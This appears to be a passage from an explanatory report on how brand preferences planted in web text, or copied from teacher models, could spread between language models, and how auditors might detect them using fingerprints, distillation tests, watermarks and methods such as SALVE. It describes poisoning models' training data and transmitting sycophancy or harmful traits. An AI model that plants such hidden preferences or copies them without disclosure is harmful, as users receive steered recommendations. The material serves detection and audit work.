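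Outsiders cannot check the account records behind Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and cites distillation as a reason for them. The open recipes show that developers train on the output of other companies' models, but estimates of the scale of covert collection come from the accusers' own counts.

### Models that give another model's name

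Models sometimes identify themselves as another company's product. After its release in December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 told some users that it was ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, because many web pages contain conversations with ChatGPT, and a model trained only on a web crawl could learn from them to call itself ChatGPT.

The answer may also come from the other model itself. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as their own models'. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A customer who asked Kimi for its name during that time could have been told "Claude" because Claude was the model replying. A model that gives its own name may still have been trained on another model's output, since a developer can replace the teacher's name in the data before training.

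Forwarding could also distort measurements of agreement, because a study that queried Kimi while requests were being forwarded to Claude might have compared Claude with itself. There is no sign that this happened in Parikh's surveys. DeepSeek forwarded requests from coding tools, which are unlike a survey request to name a tree.

### Machine-written text in web crawls

Developers who train on web crawls can take in model output even if they never meant to copy anyone. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified. This figure is a projection, and it includes pages on which AI changed only a few sentences. If such text made up a quarter of the words on those pages, and all pages were equally long, it would account for about 18% of the words on all newly indexed pages. The paper also cites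 a roughly fourfold rise in AI text among top-ranked search results between 2023 and 2025.

The share of machine-written text in training data could be quite different. Crawlers return to old pages, and developers often include crawls from before chatbots became common. Developers also discard most pages, and a filter that favours fluent prose might keep more machine-written pages than human ones. Because the machine-written text comes from many models, one model's peculiar preference would be heavily diluted, while a preference that most models already share would appear repeatedly.

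### An illustrative calculation

A simple linear calculation shows how direct planting and copying between models might combine. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these transfers between commercial models. In each generation, every developer trains a new model, and the models' preferences follow the rule

x(next) = e + T x

Here x lists each model's excess preference, which is the number of percentage points by which it favours a brand beyond what it would without any planting. The list e gives the points that planted text adds directly in every generation. T is a table of transfers, in which an entry of 0.05 means that a model picks up 5% of another model's excess from the previous generation. If the preferences settle, they settle at

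x = e + Te + T²e + …

which adds up the direct effect, the part that models copy once, the part they copy twice, and so on.

Suppose planted text in a shared crawl shifts every model by 3 points, close to the 2.6 points that remained after SFT in the largest model Graf and colleagues trained. Suppose each model also has a total transfer of 0.2 from all the others, so it picks up a fifth of the previous generation's excess. The excess is 3 points in the first generation, 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.6 in the second, and 3.72 in the third. It settles at 3 / (1 − 0.2) = 3.75 points, so copying adds only a quarter to the crawl's direct effect.

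Alternatively, the crawl might be clean, but someone might plant a 20-point preference in one of five models and renew it in every generation. If the transfer between each pair of models is 0.05, each of the other four gains 0.05 × 20 = 1 point directly, and copying from one another brings them to about 1.2. If the planting then stops, they stay at about 1.2 for one more generation, because they still train on output from the previous version of the planted model, and then fall to about 0.2.

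The same 20-point preference does more damage in a model that serves as everyone's main teacher. If each student picks up 0.3 of its teacher's preference, and students don't influence the teacher or each other, each student gains 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. A model that learned from one of those students at the same rate would gain 1.8 points. The preference could weaken less at each step. In the preference-leakage tests, a judge's influence hardly weakened when it passed through an intermediate model, although each student there had only one teacher.

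In the documented cases, output seems to flow from a few developers to many others rather than equally among them. Anthropic's September disclosure names seven Chinese laboratories that sought Claude's output. The disclosure may exaggerate Claude's importance because Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models.

### When a preference would keep growing

If every model has the same total transfer, a renewed preference levels off as long as that total is below 1. At a total of 0.9, the crawl's 3-point effect would level off at 30 points, and at 1 it would grow by another 3 points in every generation. When the totals differ, the preference levels off if the largest eigenvalue of T is below 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each round of training eventually multiplies an existing preference.

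Runaway growth also requires a loop that returns a preference to the model it came from. If two models train on each other, with transfers of 1.5 and 0.5, a preference that goes once around the loop shrinks to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its size, so it still settles. If one of the transfers is zero, the preference stops after one step, however large the other transfer is.

Copying alone cannot push the total above 1, because a student that reproduces a mixture of its teachers' answers and human text is no more extreme than its most extreme teacher. The total could exceed 1 only if training exaggerated the preference, which might happen with direct preference optimization (DPO) or with training that makes a model's answers less random.

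The linear rule fails for large preferences because no model can favour a brand more than 100% of the time. It also doesn't account for a brand's starting share. A push that raises a brand's share from 50% to 70% multiplies its odds by 2.3, but the same push raises an obscure brand from 2% to only about 4.5%.

Small transfers may be overestimated for a different reason. The linear calculation assumes that halving a teacher's share of the training data halves its effect. In the mixing experiments by Feng and colleagues, the effect disappeared below a certain share. The 1.2 points that each model gained from its four peers could therefore be zero in practice.

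### Two published models of contamination

Wang treats machine-written text as an infection that passes back and forth between AI models and collections of training data. A collection or a model counts as contaminated once it contains, or has trained on, enough machine-written text to measurably lower quality. Contamination persists if the basic reproduction number R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1:

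R₀ = √[ab / ((c + d)(f + g))]

| Symbol | Meaning | Monthly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Models contaminate data | 0.216 | Partly fitted to six estimates of AI text online |
| b | Data contaminates models | 0.340 | Rough estimate |
| c | Developers clean data | 0.099 | Rough estimate |
| d | Data goes out of use | 0.020 | Assumed |
| f | Developers retrain models on clean data | 0.060 | Rough estimate |
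| g | Models go out of use | 0.030 | Assumed |

These rates give an R₀ of 2.62. If there are as many models as data collections, each contaminated model contaminates 0.216 / 0.09 = 2.4 collections before its developer retrains or retires it, and each contaminated collection contaminates 0.340 / 0.119 = 2.9 models. R₀ is the square root of 2.4 × 2.9 because a full loop takes two steps. R₀ is also the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of transmissions, so the threshold has the same mathematical form as the condition for runaway growth in T.

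Little of this rests on measurement. Even the fitted rate, a, is partly assumed, because Wang calculated it by adding the observed growth in AI text to assumed rates at which data is cleaned and goes out of use. Those two assumed rates make up more than half of a. Wang got the cleaning rate by multiplying the share of machine-written text that detectors catch (about 85%) by the share of platforms that use them (about 12%). This gives a proportion, but the model uses it as a monthly rate. Wang calls the calibration illustrative. An optimistic set of rates gives a value of 1.10, and a pessimistic set gives 6.63.

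In Wang's model, contamination levels off once most of the data and models that can become contaminated already are, so an R₀ above 1 would not mean that a preference keeps growing. R₀ also doesn't measure what the machine-written text favours, so even if many models were contaminated, they could prefer different brands.

Wang's experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, suggest that human text strongly dampens the loop. When each generation trained only on its predecessor's output, perplexity rose from 33.5 to 126.9 over seven generations. When half of the text was human, it rose only to 35.9. Drawing the machine-written half from five models instead of one made no detectable difference. However, these experiments measured how well the models predicted text, and a model that predicts text well could still retain a preference.

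Wang, Niu and Li (2026; a different Wang), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, reach a more reassuring result for a single line of models. Each generation trains on all earlier data, some new human text and some output from its predecessor. They prove that the models get ever closer to the human text if the human share of the new data stays constant and the training method would work on clean data. Progress can be very slow when that share is small. When the share is what limits the rate, and it is 50%, their upper bound on the error halves each time the number of generations quadruples. At 10%, the number of generations has to multiply by 1,024 to halve the bound.

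If the human text has a constant bias, the models settle at exactly that bias. The calculation in which a 3-point effect grew to 3.75 gave a different result because it made a different assumption about what model output replaces. In the theory by Wang and colleagues, model output replaces human text. If 20% of the training data comes from models, only 80% comes from the biased source, and the direct effect falls to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. The total is then 2.4 / (1 − 0.2) = 3 points, with no amplification.

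Machine-written pages that replace human ones in a crawl would therefore preserve a shared preference without strengthening it. The preference could more plausibly grow stronger when another model adds its influence to the crawl's, as when a judge model ranks answers at a later stage of training.

Wang and colleagues assume the share of human text instead of measuring it, and their proofs do not cover models from several companies that train on one another's output. They show that if the bias in new human text shrinks over time, the models' bias eventually shrinks too. Removing a preference from its original source could therefore remove it from later models, even while developers keep training on the output of older models that still have it.

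## Detecting a preference that many models share

Comparing models reveals a preference that only one of them has, but misses one that they all share. Suppose 20 models would each recommend a certain blender in 10% of their answers. If planted text raises one model's rate to 30%, that model stands out from the other 19. If it raises all 20 to 30%, none stands out, and 30% looks like the normal rate.

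A model recommends the blender at a rate of b + c + d, where b is the rate without any planting, c is a shift that all the models share, and d is a shift in that model alone. Subtracting one model's rate from another's cancels both b and c. Measuring c therefore requires an estimate of b from outside the group.

Jo and colleagues showed that a shared pattern can easily disappear when the null model allows for question difficulty. When they tested only OpenAI models, they found almost no excess agreement, because the questions that these models all got wrong looked very hard. When they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models turned out to be correlated. Similarly, 40 random forests (classifiers built from many decision trees) that predicted people's incomes looked independent until the researchers added other kinds of classifier and 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random.

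A varied panel helps only if some of its models lack the preference. If the preference comes from a crawl that every developer uses, every model on the panel may have it. Changing the null model doesn't solve this problem either. Jo and colleagues proved that a null model with enough adjustable factors can account for any pattern of agreement, so they recommend choosing the model on theoretical grounds and reporting results under several reasonable choices.

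### Outside references

Human answers can be used to estimate the rate without planting, but they go out of date quickly. The students in Parikh's comparison answered around 2004, so their answers don't help with newer brands. The problem with a survey today is that some participants would ask a chatbot.

Older models cannot have learned from pages written after their training data ended, so their answers show what models recommended before a campaign began. Outsiders can no longer query a model once its company withdraws it, so Parikh proposes a public archive of answers. If a crawl is the suspected source, the best comparison would be models trained on different data, but these are scarce because so many training sets come from Common Crawl.

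Sales and independent product tests help show whether a brand deserves its popularity among models. Sales alone are a poor guide, because Parikh's panel often passed over the market leader with no sign that anyone had planted a preference. A change in a brand's share among models is more informative than its share at any one time. If that share doubles while sales and test results stay flat, the product itself is unlikely to be the reason.

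### Asking every release the same questions

Detecting a change requires knowing how much answers vary when nothing has changed. Parikh measured this with 41 models available in both July 2026 and early autumn. Across 31 one-word questions, the two sets of answers had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.031, hardly more than the 0.028 between random halves of the same answers. The most common answer changed only for gemstone (from sapphire to diamond) and insect (from ant to butterfly). A much larger change from one release to the next would therefore be hard to attribute to chance.

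Small changes in procedure can affect the results more than the passage of three months. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when Parikh asked an earlier panel for "a precious stone". Turning off reasoning, in the models that allow it, raised average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. Monitoring a shared preference over time would therefore require keeping the wording and settings fixed.

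Publishing the questions also lets developers train on them. Parikh predicts that models released after the census will give more varied answers than the earlier trend implied. If developers achieve this by training on the published questions, the monitor will record progress that doesn't extend to anything else. Keeping some of the questions secret would guard against that.

### Tests for related models

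When several models change together, it helps to know whether they are related. In Parikh's census, rare shared answers were weak evidence of this, because they distinguished families of related models but not individual pairs. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) instead compared whole distributions of short answers. Bruckner asked 165 models for things like a random number, a colour or a coin flip, in four languages and usually 30 times each. For a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47, and Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time.

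The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers, averaged over all questions. For 59.5% of the models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. The strangest match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, and an openly available Qwen model. The distance between them was 0.141, close to the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers (0.140) and well below that between two different models (0.463). Writer also made one of the two near-identical models that Kim and colleagues found. Bruckner presents the match as a statistical finding and does not accuse Writer of anything.

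The fingerprint can also fail to identify related models. A model that Nvidia built on Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's, which Bruckner attributes to heavy post-training. Answers can also vary with the hosting company. Bruckner compared 34 pairs in which two companies hosted the same model, and in 10 of them the answers differed more than they did in the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Someone monitoring a model who switched hosts could mistake this difference for a change in the model.

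A match does not show why two models are alike. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 unfinished sentences and compared the 20 tokens each model ranked as most likely to come next. They divided the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, so two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. They then subtracted the score for lists from unrelated sentences, to remove the effect of words that are common everywhere.

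| Relationship between two models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 |

The first two rows are based on only three pairs each, but further tests support the first. Models that two organisations had trained on the same text scored 0.35 on a similar measure, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. So training on the same text can make two models as alike as building one from the other. *TokenPrint* includes a proof that no score based on behaviour alone can tell these two histories apart when they lead to the same behaviour. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also describes output similarity as an unreliable test of whether two models are independent.

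Copying from a teacher is just as hard to recognise from a single measurement of agreement. Wu and colleagues compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, which is closely related to the model that taught four of them. The four students agreed with DeepSeek-V3 77% to 85% of the time, but two Qwen models outside that group agreed 86% of the time. Comparing a student with the model it was built on was more revealing. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 69% of the time, and the student built on it agreed 79% of the time.

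Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, turned this comparison into a test. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and calculate

score = log P(answer | later version) − log P(answer | earlier version)

averaged over tokens and answers. The teacher with the highest score is the likeliest source. Suppose the later version gives teacher A's answers an average log probability of −1.0 and teacher B's −0.8, while the earlier version gave them −1.4 and −0.9. B's answers are easier to predict, but A's gained 0.4 and B's only 0.1, so the test points to A.

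In controlled experiments with 19 students and four candidate teachers, the later version's probabilities alone identified the right teacher in only 2 cases, but subtracting the earlier version's probabilities identified it in all 19. The test assumes a single teacher at the last stage of training, and it needs token probabilities from both versions, which many companies don't provide. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1. Both models supplied training data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, so Olmo's two teachers may not have been independent sources.

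A company that wants to know who copies its models can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a method that detected 96% to 100% of the student models trained on watermarked output, for every teacher model tested, at a 5% significance level. Detection would show that a student copied the teacher, but not which preferences it acquired by doing so.

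### Reading a preference from data and weights

Open checkpoints can show at which training stage a preference appears, as they did for brand preferences that appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), but they don't identify the cause. Checkpoints from different stages also have to be run under the same conditions, because results can differ between setups. Parikh measured a surprisal of 3.57 bits for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on local hardware and 1.90 bits through a commercial service, a gap larger than many of the differences between models.

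A search of the training data can find text that openly praises a brand, but it would miss an indirect effect like the one that moved models towards Brooks.

SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) is a method for finding such hidden effects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduced it in 2026. It looks for the system prompt under which a model would be most likely to write a given dataset. If a teacher wrote the data under instructions to love cats, those instructions should predict it best, because for any prompt s

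expected prediction error = randomness in the teacher's answers + D(s)

where D(s) measures how far the model's answers under s differ from the teacher's. D(s) is zero for the teacher's own prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other.

Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so SALVE first puts 128 lists of numbers where the system prompt would go and trains them to predict the dataset, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It then asks the model to write out its system prompt, which often turns the numbers into readable text. A single attempt may produce only a generic phrase, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it generates 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts and keeps the four versions that best predict a sample of the data.

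SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number sequences written by Qwen teachers that had a favorite animal, and 18 of them named the right animal. The method that SALVE builds on got 7 of 20 right, and seven other prompt-search methods got none. SALVE also identified the animal from data that had barely affected Llama students, so a dataset can carry a preference that one model fails to learn but another might acquire. When the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same share of teacher data at which students began to change.

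The cross-model test used preference pairs that a small OLMo model had selected to transmit sycophancy or harmful behaviour. The researchers ran SALVE three times with each of five models, four of them unrelated to the OLMo model. A language model read each recovered prompt and guessed five ways it might change behaviour, and a second model checked whether any guess matched the trait. For almost every model, at least one of the three prompts clearly revealed the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never did.

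Individual runs often failed, though. One prompt that Llama 3.1 8B produced from the sycophancy data was about a friend recommending a film, and one from Qwen2.5-7B only asked for a playful tone. Another revealed the trait but also included irrelevant remarks about carbohydrates. SALVE was also less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but settled on a different text.

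In these main tests, researchers had planted a hidden effect in every dataset. A model learns thousands of things at once from a commercial dataset, and one short prompt may capture only the strongest of them, so it could easily leave out a slight preference for a blender. Running SALVE on separate parts of the data might help. SALVE would still need both the dataset and the model's weights, and it could not show whether the effect was deliberate.

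An investigator who has a model's weights but not its training data could look for traces of a preference in the weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Qwen model, called students, on number sequences from teacher models with particular traits, then translated the resulting changes in the weights into words. This identified the trait of nearly every student, from a set of 35 traits that included animals, colours and household objects. However, the method may not show whether a preference is for or against something. Students of a teacher told to hate cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a teacher told to love cats (42%), compared with 8% before training. A brand name found this way might come from either criticism or praise.

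### A monitoring example

Suppose a monitor asks one model to recommend a blender 400 times before an update and 400 times after it, and a brand's share rises from 10% to 15%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

The rise is 2.1 standard errors, and chance would produce a change at least that large about 3% of the time. That is barely detectable for one brand, and a monitor following 400 brands would get about 13 false alarms per round at that threshold. With 2,000 answers before and after, the standard error would fall to 1 point, and the same rise would be hard to attribute to chance.

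Pooling models has a similar effect. If 20 models each gave 400 answers before and after, and the brand's average share rose by 5 points, the sampling error would be 2.3/√20, or about 0.5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the rise. But if the company had started making a better blender, that would shift the models just as consistently as planted text, so adding more answers or models can't show which of the two caused the rise.

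The monitor could compare the brand with others whose products improved by about as much in independent tests. These should preferably be in other categories, because shares within a category add up to 100%, so one blender's gain lowers the combined share of the rest. If the comparison brands gained 4 points on average, only 1 point of the 5-point gain needs another explanation, but if they gained nothing, all 5 points do. That explanation could be planted text, but it could also be an advertising campaign or a popular video.

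### Telling a common crawl from one teacher

Models with earlier data cut-offs can help show how the preference reached the others. Suppose the monitor knows which models were trained on pages from after the suspected planting, and which were trained on the output of a particular teacher. The table divides 20 models into four groups of five and shows the rise in the brand's share, in percentage points, under each explanation. The average rise is 5 points under both.

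| Web data | Trained on the teacher's output | Source is the crawl | Source is the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | Yes | +10 | +10 |
| Recent | No | +10 | 0 |
| Earlier | Yes | 0 | +10 |
| Earlier | No | 0 | 0 |

The monitor tests whether the crawl had an effect by comparing the ten models trained on recent data with the ten trained on earlier data. The sampling error of that comparison is about 1 point. Models also change for other reasons, and if those changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, the error grows to about 2 points, which is still small enough to make a 10-point difference clear.

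A second way to check where a preference came from is to look at when it appeared and at which training stage. If it came from the crawl, base models with recent data should already have it. If it came from a teacher model, the teacher should show it first and its students later, usually during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or DPO. The check is less reliable for developers who also use another model's output in pretraining.

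In practice, a preference could spread by both routes. If the teacher learned the preference from the crawl and passed on 30% of it, the four groups would rise by 13, 10, 3 and 0 points. A rise in the last group, which has neither recent data nor the teacher's output, would suggest another cause, such as live web search, a changed setting or an unannounced update.

An improvement in the product would produce the same pattern as praise planted in the crawl, because news of the improvement also reaches models through recent pages. The table can therefore show that a preference came from recent pages, but not whether someone planted it there. Evidence of planting would have to come from the pages themselves, such as the same praise posted in hundreds of comment sections by newly created accounts.

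### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders cannot sort commercial models into these four groups today. To make that possible, developers would have to disclose:

- the dates and sources of the web crawls in each model's pretraining data
- which other models wrote, scored or ranked training data, at which stage, and for how much of it
- when they update a model without changing its name, and which default settings they change
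- answers and token probabilities from base models and earlier versions, including withdrawn ones

An investigator could send each developer a suspicious passage and ask how many copies survived its filters, so developers would not have to publish their training text. These counts would replace estimates like the 0.13% for planted comments. Developers that have copied a rival's model without permission are the least likely to disclose them, so watermarks and the tests by Rawat and colleagues would still be necessary.

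Questioning the models is inexpensive. Bruckner collected 326,047 one-word answers for $34.44. Asking 20 models about 42 product categories 400 times each would take 336,000 answers per round, though longer answers and reasoning would be more expensive. A university group or a consumer organisation could afford this, and neither would have the conflict of interest of a company that sells brand visibility. Parikh's proposed public monitor would repeat the questions for every model release and keep the transcripts.

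Only developers, and auditors they let in, have the access needed to search the data and run SALVE. Each developer sees only its own data, so tracing a preference across several companies would require an auditor that competitors trust with their records. Researchers could first test the whole procedure on open models by planting a preference for a brand in a copy of the Olmo 3 data and asking a second team, which does not know the brand, to find it.
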